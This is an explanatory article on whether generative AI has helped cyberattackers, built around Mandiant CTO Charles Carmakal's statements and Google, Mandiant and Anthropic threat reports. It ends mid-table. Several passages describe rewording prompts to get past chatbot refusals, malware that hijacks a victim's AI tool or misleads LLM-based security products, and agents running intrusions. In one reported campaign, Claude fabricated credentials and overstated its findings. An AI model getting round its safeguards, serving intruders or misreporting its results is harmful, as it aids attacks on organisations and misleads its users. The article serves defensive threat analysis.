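# Charles Carmakal on how much generative AI has helped attackers

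## Carmakal, Mandiant and the first assessments, 2023 to 2024

Charles Carmakal is the chief technology officer of Mandiant Consulting, the part of Google Cloud that organisations call when someone has broken into their computers. In 2024 and 2025 he spoke publicly about how much generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or speech) had helped attackers. He said they used it for research, better phishing emails and similar tasks, but that it had not meaningfully enabled break-ins. Others in computer security had sounded more worried after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A research head at the security firm Check Point told Fortune (2023) that her team had got it to generate every stage of an attack.

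Kevin Mandia founded Mandiant as a breach-investigation firm and later sold it to Google for $5.4 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon’s new board member is a cybersecurity founder who sold his last*). Carmakal oversees its incident responders, analysts and consultants. According to *Charles Carmakal*, a profile by Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG, he led the teams that responded to some of the best-known intrusions of recent years, including the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the payments company Change Healthcare. He was previously a director at the consultancy PwC, and he teaches a graduate course on cybersecurity at Columbia University.

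In incident response, a client hires Mandiant to find out how an attacker got in and what they took, remove the attacker, and get the systems running again. Mandiant's yearly caseload is the main evidence behind Carmakal's view of AI, and the firm publishes an anonymised digest of it each year as *M-Trends*. *M-Trends 2026* reports more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Few people outside the intelligence services see so many break-ins from the inside, though Mandiant's investigators see them after the fact, through the traces that attackers leave on victims' machines.

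### Where a chatbot could help

Break-ins tend to follow the same stages. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined what the language models of the day could add at each stage.

An attacker begins by finding out who works at the target organisation, what their email addresses are and which software it runs. A chatbot with web access can gather and summarise this public information, which saves time for a criminal targeting many companies. It finds little that an ordinary search would miss, and skilled attackers already have tools for scanning networks. Chatbots also made things up, and an attacker is worse off with an invented network address than without one.

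The next step is initial access, when the attacker gets inside. Among 2023 intrusions in which investigators could identify how this happened, exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) accounted for 38 percent, phishing for 17, an earlier compromise for 15 and stolen credentials for 10, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024). The most obvious use of a chatbot here, writing a persuasive email in good English or Japanese, helps with phishing. But Hamin and Scott cite two studies in which people who knew how to write phishing emails got more clicks than a language model did, so the gain went mainly to attackers who wrote badly, lacked the language or wanted volume. Cloned voices and faked video helped skilled attackers more than generated text did.

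The models of 2023 were weak at exploits, the more common way in. Attackers most want zero-days, flaws they can use before the maker knows of them or has patched them. In one test that Hamin and Scott describe, GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, did little better at spotting flaws in Java code than a program that guessed according to how common each flaw was.

Once inside a network, an attacker usually has to move through it, collecting passwords and higher privileges until they can reach something valuable. A chatbot can write the short commands that search a file system for credentials, but experienced intruders have had good tools for this for years.

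The last stage is theft or extortion. Mandiant found data theft in 37 percent of its 2023 investigations and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, in 23 percent. ChatGPT refused direct requests to write ransomware, but it would write the code to find files and the code to encrypt them for a user who knew how to split up the request. A user who knew that hardly needed the help, and less skilled attackers could rent finished ransomware from a criminal supplier.

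Hamin and Scott's verdicts, including one for the work of hiding from defenders that runs through all the stages, were these:

| Stage | Could the AI of early 2024 make skilled attackers more capable? | Could it bring in unskilled attackers, or let them do more? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | Maybe | Yes |
| Initial access by social engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Initial access through new software flaws | No, though likely to improve | No |
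| Movement through the network | No | Maybe, if reliable |
| Theft or extortion | No | Maybe, if reliable |
| Hiding from defenders | No, though likely to improve | No |

Social engineering, in the second row, means deceiving people into giving access or information, whether by email or by phone.

A "yes" in that table can stand for very different amounts of help. An incremental gain lets an attacker do a familiar task faster, more cheaply or somewhat better. The security firm Expel found an example when phishers accidentally sent their own script to their targets. Expel's *How phishing threat actors are using AI* reports that every variable had a sensible name and every function had a comment explaining its purpose, which the firm took as signs that a language model had written the script. Criminals wrote such scripts long before ChatGPT, but this one took less effort.

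A transformative gain lets attackers do something they could not do before, or run whole attacks without people. For example, a person with no technical skill could name a company to an AI agent and get back the company's files. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that plans and carries out a series of steps. In early 2024, Hamin and Scott saw no evidence that a language model could complete even several stages of an attack without a human stepping in.

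It is sometimes hard to tell a new ability from a saving in cost. A fraudster who speaks no Japanese but now writes fluent Japanese lures has, strictly, gained a new ability, but it seems fairer to count this as a saving in cost, because the fraudster could always have paid a translator and the lure still has to work on someone. Cases are harder to classify when many small savings together bring in people who would otherwise not have bothered.

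### The record for 2023

The public statements on this question in 2023 came from Carmakal's company and colleagues rather than from Carmakal. That September, Mandiant held its mWISE conference, where Mandia promoted AI as a help to defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you might have missed from the mWISE Conference* (2023) quotes Carmakal on a different subject, the stigma that stops companies from sharing what they learn from a breach.

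Mandiant had published its position a month earlier, on 17 August. Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023), in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, drew on the firm's own observations and published accounts since 2019. ("Threat actor" is the industry's term for any person, criminal group or state body that attacks computer systems.) They concluded that the use of AI in intrusions "remains limited and primarily related to social engineering". Propagandists had adopted it much faster. Since 2019 Mandiant had found AI-generated faces on fake profiles run by groups aligned with Russia, China, Iran and several other states, and a pro-Chinese campaign that Mandiant calls DRAGONBRIDGE had released video with an artificial newsreader.

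The evidence for intrusions was thinner, and much of it showed interest in AI rather than use. A North Korean espionage group, APT43, had logged on to widely available language models, but Mandiant could not establish why. Between January and March 2023, sellers on underground forums had advertised access to language models and code that the models had written. But fraudsters had used AI to doctor voice and video in scams that trick companies into sending payments, and North Korean spies had used it to alter images to get past identity checks.

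Cantos and colleagues' main finding was that little had happened, but they expected that to change. They judged that generative AI could significantly augment attackers with few resources, and compared it with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two packages of ready-made attack tools that had already given amateurs access to professional methods. This comes close to forecasting a transformative gain for unskilled attackers, though they added that use might stay limited in the near term.

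Sandra Joyce, then vice president of Mandiant Intelligence, went further on the day the paper came out. She told Dark Reading (*Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now*, 2023) that Mandiant had not responded to a single incident in which AI had played "even a minor role, as far as we know". Defenders, who were using AI to analyse suspicious scripts and write detection rules, had the advantage for the moment.

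Joyce's statement probably differs from her colleagues' paper, which describes doctored voices and images, because the two cover different material. Joyce was talking about incidents that Mandiant had responded to, whereas Cantos and colleagues also drew on intelligence work, forum posts and news reports. Her qualifier "as far as we know" matters too, because a phishing email doesn't show who or what wrote it. John Hultquist, another Mandiant executive, said in a 2024 conference talk, recounted by Expel, that attackers would mostly use AI to work more efficiently and that defenders would often be unable to see where.

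### Carmakal in 2024

By the start of 2024 Mandiant had first-hand evidence that a cloned voice could help an intruder get into a company's systems. *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024) describes a late 2023 exercise by the firm's red team, consultants who play the attacker with a client's permission. The team cloned the voice of a member of the client's security staff. They gathered job titles, phone numbers and locations, picked out employees who would know the voice, and called them from a disguised number. Several calls went to voicemail before a security administrator answered, "Hey boss, what's up?" The caller blamed a fault in the client's remote-access software, whose supplier had just had a worldwide outage. The administrator clicked past warnings from two Microsoft products, then downloaded and ran the team's malicious file.

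This was initial access, the step at which Mandiant said attackers were making little use of AI. It was also a single case, in which the client had consented to the use of the voice and a lucky outage made the story believable. People did the research, chose the targets and planned the pretext, while the AI made an old trick more convincing. By the definitions above, that is an incremental gain, though it was enough to fool a security professional. When Astranova and Issa published the case in July 2024, they still described attackers' own use of generative AI as relatively limited. One possible reason is that older methods still worked. Press reports relayed by SiliconANGLE attributed the September 2023 ransomware attack on the casino company MGM Resorts to social engineering of a company help line.

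Carmakal made his clearest statement of the period two months later, in a video interview at the 2024 mWISE conference, which SiliconANGLE's *Healthcare becomes prime target for cyberattacks as security industry defends against AI-generated* (2024) reports. Most of the interview was about ransomware attacks on hospitals and the value of arrests and seizures. He said Mandiant responds to about 1,300 security events a year and looks at how attackers use generative AI in them. In general, he said, "it's not really being used by adversaries to break into organizations", though he allowed for "maybe some research being done" and "perhaps" some help with better phishing emails.

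Carmakal's statement is more hedged than a short quotation suggests. He said "for the most part" twice. The statement covers break-ins at organisations, not propaganda or fraud against private individuals, and both uses he names are incremental gains at the early stages of an attack. It also concedes slightly more than Joyce's "not even a minor role" thirteen months earlier, since it allows for some research and perhaps some emails. In the published remarks he didn't say how many incidents involved AI, so the 1,300 reflects the volume of Mandiant's work, not how often it found AI in use. Google Cloud Security sponsored the segment but had no editorial control, according to SiliconANGLE. In the same interview he advised companies to prepare for the common attacks and not to become "too obsessed with the edge cases", which in 2024 evidently still included AI for him.

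### A test with novices

Hamin and Scott also watched people try to hack with a chatbot, which provides a check from outside Mandiant. For a week in June 2023, four participants each played two online war games, which are puzzles that teach the basics of breaking into systems. Three had never written code, the fourth had three years' coding experience, and none had more than a slight background in hacking. In one game, players had to find hidden files on a remote server, search them for secrets and send data out. In the other, they attacked a website by altering cookies, entering malicious text into forms or uploading harmful files. Each level yielded a password for the next, harder one. On each level, a player could use either ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web pages. Hamin and Scott recorded how long each level took, how hard the player found it, and what the player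 thought of the tool.

ChatGPT did well on small, well-defined requests. Players who needed a command to find a string of text in a pile of files got it much faster than by searching, and could ask what the command did. It did worse as the levels came to resemble real hacking. Its safeguards blocked general questions about gaining unauthorised access, though rewording often got round them. (Asking it to play a clown who made balloon animals in the shape of an attack was less dependable.)

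Its errors hindered players more than its refusals did. On one of the hardest web levels, where players had to reverse an encryption routine, it wrote code that undid the steps in the wrong order and stated results for code it had never run. One answer had 25 of 30 characters right, with the mistakes in the middle, where a player was least likely to notice them. Another wrong value misled a participant for more than an hour. An expert might have caught such errors, but these players could not, so the tool fell short of many people's expectation that it would turn beginners into hackers.

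Four people are too few to measure an effect, and Hamin and Scott report their observations and the players' comments rather than a statistical comparison of times. The games had no defenders watching for intruders. None of the players was an expert, so the experiment cannot show what an experienced criminal would have gained, and experienced criminals account for much of what Mandiant investigates. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, three months before the games began, and Hamin and Scott recommended repeating the exercise with newer systems.

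## The 2025 claim that AI had not meaningfully enabled break-ins

Carmakal made his clearest statement on attackers' use of AI in April 2025, when he spoke to the trade publication ITPro at Google Cloud's annual conference. Much of the conversation was about Chinese espionage and which AI suppliers companies trust. ITPro's *Foreign AI model launches may have improved trust in US AI developers* quotes him as saying that Mandiant responds to "north of a thousand incidents every year" and that, in those incidents, "AI hasn't meaningfully enabled an adversary to break into an organization".

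This was firmer than his answer the previous September, which he had qualified with "for the most part". He mentioned only small uses, such as attackers taking shortcuts in their research or asking AI which commands would create a reverse SSH tunnel. This is an encrypted connection that a compromised machine opens to the attacker, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The attacker must already have access to the machine to create one, so in that example AI helped only after the break-in.

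He also dismissed fears of what ITPro called "super malware" made with AI, and said that AI was still helping defenders more than attackers. For example, he said models could help find flaws in code, including open-source code, on a scale that people cannot manage. The article gives no figures for this, and attackers can read open-source code too.

He was more worried about Chinese state hackers, who were getting in through zero-days in routers, firewalls and VPNs, the systems that let staff connect from outside. In Ahead of the Threat's *Episode Six* (2025), an FBI podcast from the start of the year, he had discussed hackers who tricked company help desks into letting them in. Slice of Technology's *Charles Carmakal, CTO at Mandiant* (2024), a podcast made with the AI conference HumanX and released that November, dealt with AI more directly. But HumanX's summary suggests that he spoke mostly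 about AI as a tool for defenders, for example in spotting deepfakes around elections.

### The North Korean exception

Carmakal told ITPro that one of the most prominent malicious uses of AI he had seen was by North Koreans seeking jobs. He said more than a thousand were applying for and getting jobs at Western organisations, using deepfakes and cloned voices to hide their identities. Most did the work and collected the pay, which went towards a nuclear programme, but some did more harm. ITPro notes that the security firm KnowBe4 accidentally hired one in 2024, who quickly began installing malware on a work computer.

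This exception fits awkwardly with his main claim. Carmakal evidently didn't count getting hired under false pretenses as a break-in, and in the ordinary sense it isn't one, but the employer then gives the impostor a laptop and a password. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* lists malicious insiders among the ways attackers first get into a victim's systems. Insiders accounted for 6 percent of the 2025 intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, and most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers. If a deepfake got such a worker hired, AI contributed to initial access.

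The workers also relied on helpers in the United States, who collected their laptops and sometimes turned up at the office with fake identity documents. Neither Carmakal nor *M-Trends 2026* reports how many of the hires depended on AI, so the 6 percent is an upper limit on what AI contributed through them.

### State hackers on Gemini

Mandiant's investigators rarely see what attackers type into a chatbot, but Google can see some of what they type into its own chatbot, Gemini. In January 2025, three months before the ITPro interview, Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report by its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). GTIG works with Mandiant and tracks government-backed hackers by the technical signals they leave. It matched those signals to activity on Gemini, and its analysts then reviewed the hackers' prompts, partly with the help of a language model.

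They found users from more than 20 countries. Iranian groups used Gemini the most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian hacking groups' use. The requests were mostly mundane:

| Country | Groups using Gemini | Examples of what they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| China | More than 20 | How to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network |
| Iran | More than 10 | Text tailored to a US defence organisation; a list of critical software flaws from 2023 |
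| North Korea | 9 | Cover letters for job advertisements; code to record from a webcam |
| Russia | 3 | Publicly available malware rewritten in another programming language |

GTIG compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to save time. When hackers asked for something openly malicious, Gemini usually refused, and the ready-made prompts they pasted in to get round its safeguards didn't work. GTIG concluded that the hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities", which amounts to an incremental gain. It expected less skilled attackers to learn and build tools faster, but thought current models alone were unlikely to give attackers a breakthrough.

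This supports Carmakal with evidence from the attacker's side, where his own is weakest, but it also has gaps. A prompt shows what a hacker wanted and gives little indication of whether the answer helped in an attack. GTIG could sometimes link prompts to known targets. A North Korean group, for example, had already tried to hack some of the organisations it researched on Gemini. GTIG saw little use by Russian groups and offered several possible reasons, including that they were avoiding Western services or running models on their own machines. Hackers who took such precautions would be missing from the data.

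The study of prompts also left out ordinary criminals, for whom GTIG relied on forum advertisements, press reports and other scattered evidence. That is a large omission for checking Carmakal's claim, because 41 percent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025 were after money and 16 percent were spies, according to the executive edition of its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

### The breaches of 2025

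*M-Trends 2026* covers investigations from January to December 2025, so most of its evidence is from after the interview, but the firm's judgement had barely changed. Attackers were using AI more, especially in the early stages of an attack, but Kutscher and his colleagues did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". They wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

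The figures for email phishing are the most interesting test, because nearly everyone expected AI to help attackers write better emails. Email phishing started 22 percent of intrusions in 2022, 17 percent in 2023, 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025, again counting only cases where Mandiant could tell how the attacker got in. Luke McNamara, deputy chief analyst at GTIG, had already pointed out the decline in a late 2025 interview with Computer Weekly, *Google: Don't get distracted by AI, focus on real cyber threats*. He said that people overemphasised AI's role in attacks and that it had played no part in some of the most damaging breaches. He also said "We haven't seen that future yet" about novices using AI to match elite hackers.

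McNamara works for the same company and drew on the same cases, so his account adds little independent support. The decline is real evidence against a wave of AI-written emails overwhelming companies, but it is measured as a share of the total, which could have fallen because other methods grew. Mandiant also changed its categories for 2025 to separate email from live conversation. The 17 percent it now gives for email phishing in 2023 is the figure it originally published for phishing in general, so some of the latest drop may come from the new categories.

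Voice phishing rose to 11 percent and became the second most common way in, behind software exploits at 32 percent. *M-Trends 2026* describes the method as a live person steering a conversation, and its two main examples don't require AI. One group rang help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets. Another persuaded staff to authorise a doctored version of a legitimate business application. Some callers may have used AI to clone or disguise voices, but Mandiant doesn't mention any who did.

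Attacks also became faster in two ways, neither of which Kutscher attributes to AI. The average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw fell to an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attackers struck, on average, a week before the patch was released. Kutscher points to the growing use of zero-days. The median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. He attributes this to closer cooperation, with the first group installing the second group's tools during the original infection.

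Mandiant did investigate one case with clear evidence that attackers used AI. They had tampered with a software package that developers download, and it installed a credential-stealing program called QUIETVAULT. The program checked whether the victim's machine had an AI command-line tool. If it found one, it gave the tool a prewritten prompt to search for configuration files, then looked for access tokens and copied any it found to a public website. The attackers had already gained access to the machine through the package before QUIETVAULT used the AI tool, so the case is compatible with Carmakal's claim about break-ins.

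*M-Trends 2026* is harder to reconcile with Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), dated 9 March, which says that in 2025 attackers moved from experiments with AI to "full operationalization", and that AI had "fundamentally changed the speed and scale of attacks". Four days later, Kutscher (2026) made a more measured claim in *New Mandiant AI security report*, that attackers had at first used AI mainly to save effort and that this was "beginning to change". GTIG had reported a similar shift in November 2025. Attackers could have had better AI tools even if those tools had caused few breaches. But if AI had fundamentally changed the speed of attacks, one would expect Mandiant's annual account of its own cases to link at least one of its speed figures to AI.

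The stronger language appeared in Kutscher's Google Cloud article, which ends by urging companies to adopt AI-powered defence and inviting them to hire Mandiant Consulting. Carmakal's interview also took place at a sales event, where Google was announcing a security suite that uses AI agents. Google benefits when customers fear attackers with AI, which makes Carmakal's view that AI had not meaningfully enabled break-ins somewhat more credible. His belief that AI favours defenders deserves more suspicion because it helps Google sell these products. Google also makes Gemini, so it has an interest in finding that Gemini gives hackers little help.

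### How much a caseload can prove

Investigators often cannot see where attackers use AI, which is the more basic difficulty Hultquist raised in the talk Expel recounted. In Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* (2025), Kevin Mandia likewise predicted that people probably wouldn't know when an AI agent had carried out an attack. Attackers do sometimes leave evidence by mistake. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a large collection of prompt logs, the records that AI coding assistants leave on the machines where they run. Those logs can be very revealing, but an investigator has to find the machine that holds them, which may well be the attacker's own.

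Suppose Mandiant had examined 1,300 break-ins, the yearly number of events that Carmakal gave SiliconANGLE in 2024, and had seen no sign of AI in any of them. (Carmakal has not claimed that the number was zero.) Let *p* be the true share of break-ins in which AI helped, and *d* the chance that an investigator would recognise such a case. The probability of a sighting in each case is then *pd*, and if the cases are a random sample, the probability of no sightings at all is (1 − *pd*)^1300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on *p* of about 0.0023 divided by *d*. This is the highest share reasonably consistent with no sightings.

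| AI-aided cases that investigators would recognise | Upper bound on the share of break-ins aided by AI | Equivalent number out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23% | 3 |
| One in five | 1.2% | 15 |
| One in twenty | 4.6% | 60 |
| One in a hundred | 23% | 299 |

If every AI-aided case were recognisable, a year without sightings would be strong evidence that such cases were rare. If investigators could recognise only one in twenty, there might have been 60 of them. Doubling the caseload would only halve the bound, and *d*, the share of AI-aided cases that investigators could recognise, is unknown. It must also vary with how the AI was used. It would be close to one for something like QUIETVAULT, which contains its prompt, and close to zero for a chatbot that explained a command or tidied up an email.

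Mandiant's cases are not a random sample of break-ins. Its clients know they have been breached and can pay for an investigation. Carmakal would probably never hear of an amateur who used a chatbot to rob a small business, though that is the sort of person AI might turn into a hacker. Even in the cases Mandiant investigates, evidence can be missing. Intruders using a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM stayed inside networks for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant, but companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruders got in was often gone by the time anyone looked.

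Carmakal did not say what would count as "meaningfully" enabling a break-in. He might have meant that no break-in would have failed without AI, or that AI never saved an attacker much time. The first claim is much easier to defend and also seems the more natural reading of "enabled".

On that reading, it matters less that investigators usually can't see whether an attacker used a chatbot. If they find that a help desk reset a stranger's password, they know what made the break-in possible. The caller may have asked a chatbot for employees' names, but a search engine would have worked nearly as well. The same is true when an attacker logged in with a stolen password that still worked. Mandiant can establish facts like these in many of its cases, and they support Carmakal's claim.

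The evidence supports Carmakal's claim less well on software flaws. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 cases, in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days at first. An investigator can recover the code used in a break-in without learning whether a person or a model found the flaw. GTIG's study gives the claim some support for the period before the interview, since the state hackers using Gemini had mostly asked about flaws that were already public.

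Examining break-ins case by case also cannot show whether AI has increased the number of attacks. If AI let a gang of five attack as many companies as a gang of fifty, each break-in would still depend on some ordinary weakness and look ordinary to investigators. The extra attacks would show up in the total number of break-ins across the economy, which Mandiant's percentages do not measure.

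## AI agents and AI-found flaws, November 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, GTIG described state hackers who used Gemini to save time. By November, it thought attackers had gone further. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published seven months after Carmakal's ITPro interview, lists five malicious programs with AI features, most of which send requests to a language model while they run.

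| Program | What the AI feature was for | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Getting commands from a model to collect documents and system details | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching the victim's machine for secrets with the victim's own AI tool | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Misleading security products that rely on a language model | Used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Having Gemini rewrite the program's code to get past antivirus software | Experimental |
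| PROMPTLOCK | Generating ransomware scripts on the spot | Experimental |

APT28, a Russian government group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time GTIG had seen a program of this kind in a live operation. Programmers normally write commands into malware, but PROMPTSTEAL requested them from a freely available Chinese model and ran whatever came back. The commands copied documents, which spies have long used malware to do, so the benefit was probably that changing code is harder to detect. PROMPTFLUX was less advanced. Its developers had switched off the self-rewriting function, and GTIG judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's network.

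GTIG also found hackers getting around Gemini's safeguards, which had mostly held in January. Gemini refused to help one China-linked user with a compromised system, but helped after the user claimed to be in a hacking competition. Using a chatbot could also expose hackers' operations. An Iranian group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

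### An espionage campaign run mostly by a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a larger change the same month. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude as an agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude also overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

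In *Zero-Day Zero*, a blog post for the security firm Qualys, Abbasi (2025) called the campaign a watershed and noted that the agent hadn't needed exotic zero-days. Both points seem right. In early 2024 Hamin and Scott had seen no evidence that a model could complete even several stages of an attack alone, and now one had done most of the work in real intrusions. A well-staffed state group could presumably have attacked the same targets by hand, but that would have taken far more staff time.

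The campaign took place after Carmakal's April 2025 statement, so it doesn't show that he was wrong at the time. But it adds to the doubts about how much an investigator's caseload can prove. Anthropic could see the hackers' requests to its model, while an investigator at one of the victims would have had a harder time telling an AI agent from a fast team of people. Google was still seeing less use of agents in February 2026, when GTIG wrote on the Google Cloud site that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents to support their malware and tools.

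### Carmakal in April 2026

Carmakal returned to the subject at Google Cloud's annual conference in April 2026, in a joint video interview with Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. By then the discussion had moved from chatbots to software flaws. Anthropic had just released Mythos, a model focused on cybersecurity. On 16 April, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) had warned on Google Cloud's behalf of a "critical window of risk" before AI made software harder to attack.

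In the transcript published by theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video service, Carmakal said the latest models were very good at finding flaws, and he wanted organisations to find and fix as many as possible before adversaries found them. He said companies using Gemini and other models were finding flaws that had been in their products for five, ten or twenty years.

He also said that "the paradigm is shifting right now". He was talking about a change in how people find flaws, and mainly about defenders. He made the remark while explaining how companies use AI to check software they have already sold, and immediately went on to predict "a lot of security gains". It sounds like a retreat from his 2025 view only when quoted without that context.

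The two guests disagreed on who was ahead. Adamski said that adversaries "may have the advantage", though she was on "team defense". Carmakal put himself on the same team but believed that defenders had the advantage "today". His fullest reason was that defenders had access to capabilities that attackers lacked. He expected attackers to catch up by building models, stealing them, or copying them through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. SiliconANGLE's *Defenders strike back* (2026), a write-up of the interview, calls the advantage "structural", which is stronger than anything he said.

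Carmakal closed by saying that he expected a surge of newly discovered flaws. He asked whether companies could still take 30 days to install a patch, when many already had tens of thousands of known flaws in their systems. He had also said that when his team tested the AI applications companies were building for themselves, it found basic weaknesses in most of them and could break into the systems behind them.

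A year earlier he had dismissed fears of AI "super malware" and treated automated flaw-finding mainly as a help to defenders. He now expected attackers to gain the same ability and thought companies should hurry because of it. The hosts never asked what Mandiant was seeing in its cases, and he did not say whether his 2025 claim that AI had not begun to enable break-ins still held.

PwC sponsored the segment, though SiliconANGLE says sponsors had no editorial control, and both guests' firms sell security services. Carmakal seems to have made no later public statement on attackers' use of AI. Google and Mandiant, where he works, published stronger claims in the following months, which he may or may not share.

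### A zero-day exploit made with AI

On 11 May, a few weeks after the interview, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent cybercriminals were planning a mass attack on users of a popular open-source system administration tool. Their script bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. GTIG alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

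GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its analysts pointed to the script, which was full of tutorial-style explanations and included an invented severity score. They also thought language models were well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the authentication rule. Conventional scanning programs look mainly for crashes and mishandled input and would tend to miss such a contradiction, whereas a model can detect it from the code.

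The evidence that AI wrote the exploit is stronger than the evidence that it found the flaw. Expel had recognised an AI-written phishing script by similar signs, but a person could have found the contradiction by reading the code and then had a model write the exploit. GTIG didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, so it presumably had no prompts that would show whether a model found the flaw. The exploit also required a valid username and password, which the criminals would still have had to steal, guess or buy.

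GTIG saw state hackers pursuing the same kind of work. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, a task GTIG thought would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group had used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Attackers' most common use of language models was still research and troubleshooting, much as Carmakal had described in 2024 and 2025.

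### Agents in live intrusions

By autumn GTIG was describing attacks in which agents did much more. In one example from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for September 2026, reported by CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker compromised an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using a coding chatbot and a set of prepared instructions for agents.

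John Hultquist, now GTIG's chief analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that AI had helped the operations of threat actors in general. The word "assume" is notable because he had earlier doubted that defenders could see where attackers used AI. Attackers did not always break in by new methods. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder in the September report who entered a victim's cloud through an exposed access token, then switched on AI services there and requested more graphics hardware to run them.

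On 30 October GTIG and Mandiant published Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against tools that attackers had taken from penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. The tools connect a language model to scanning and attack software. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that they can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics according to how the target responds. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

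Microsoft linked another of these tools, CyberStrikeAI, to an attack on an internet provider. The intruders accessed subscriber records and planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). In Mandiant's one clear case from 2025, by contrast, the AI only searched a machine the attackers already controlled.

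The strongest claim came on 16 November, in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for that month. Analysts had found an unprotected server that held data stolen from victims and a system called exploit_agent, in which several agents worked together using both leading commercial models and models run locally. The system worked in four steps:

1. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after the maker released a patch.
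2. It worked out from the changes which flaw the patch had fixed.
3. It wrote an exploit for that flaw.
4. It launched the exploit, with no person approving it.

Comments in the files were in Russian, and the victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG did not name a group or a state.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. He and Markovic quote a narrower claim from Google, that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Someone still had to set up the system and connect it to the models, and it was labelled a pilot in its configuration. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks, and Otto doesn't report how many victims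 the attackers reached through exploit_agent rather than by those older methods.

Even on the narrower reading, this is the closest thing so far to a transformative gain, because the system could go from a new patch to an attack without human involvement. The flaws it exploited already had patches, so a company that updated quickly enough would have been safe from those exploits. Carmakal's question about 30-day patching therefore looks well chosen. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a blog post published the same day, promotes a Google security product alongside the finding, which is a reason to rely on the details more than on the headline.

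Google's analysts wrote that the mechanics of the intrusions "remain the same", with attackers using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched systems. They also wrote that the new tools "trade stealth for velocity". The tools leave a lot of traffic and code behind, which makes them easier to catch.

The noise also makes these tools easier for Mandiant's investigators to recognise than a chatbot's help. Mandiant would probably have noticed if attackers had used them widely in 2025, so their appearance in 2026 looks like a real increase in use and not just better detection. GTIG expects later versions to be stealthier. If they are, future caseloads will be a less reliable guide to how widely attackers use them.

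### How many flaws attackers exploited

Otto reports that in August 2026 attackers exploited 22 zero-days that Google knew of, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance less than once in 400 months. But attackers often use several flaws together, so the count varies more than that calculation assumes, and the August figure could still be a fluke. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

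The August figure comes from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. Greig (2026), in The Record's *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported that public disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited 141 flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. GTIG attributed the increase to the fast use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It thought attackers might find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws.

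A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the zero-day counts and the totals cover the same set of flaws and that the figure of 11 is the average for January to July.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
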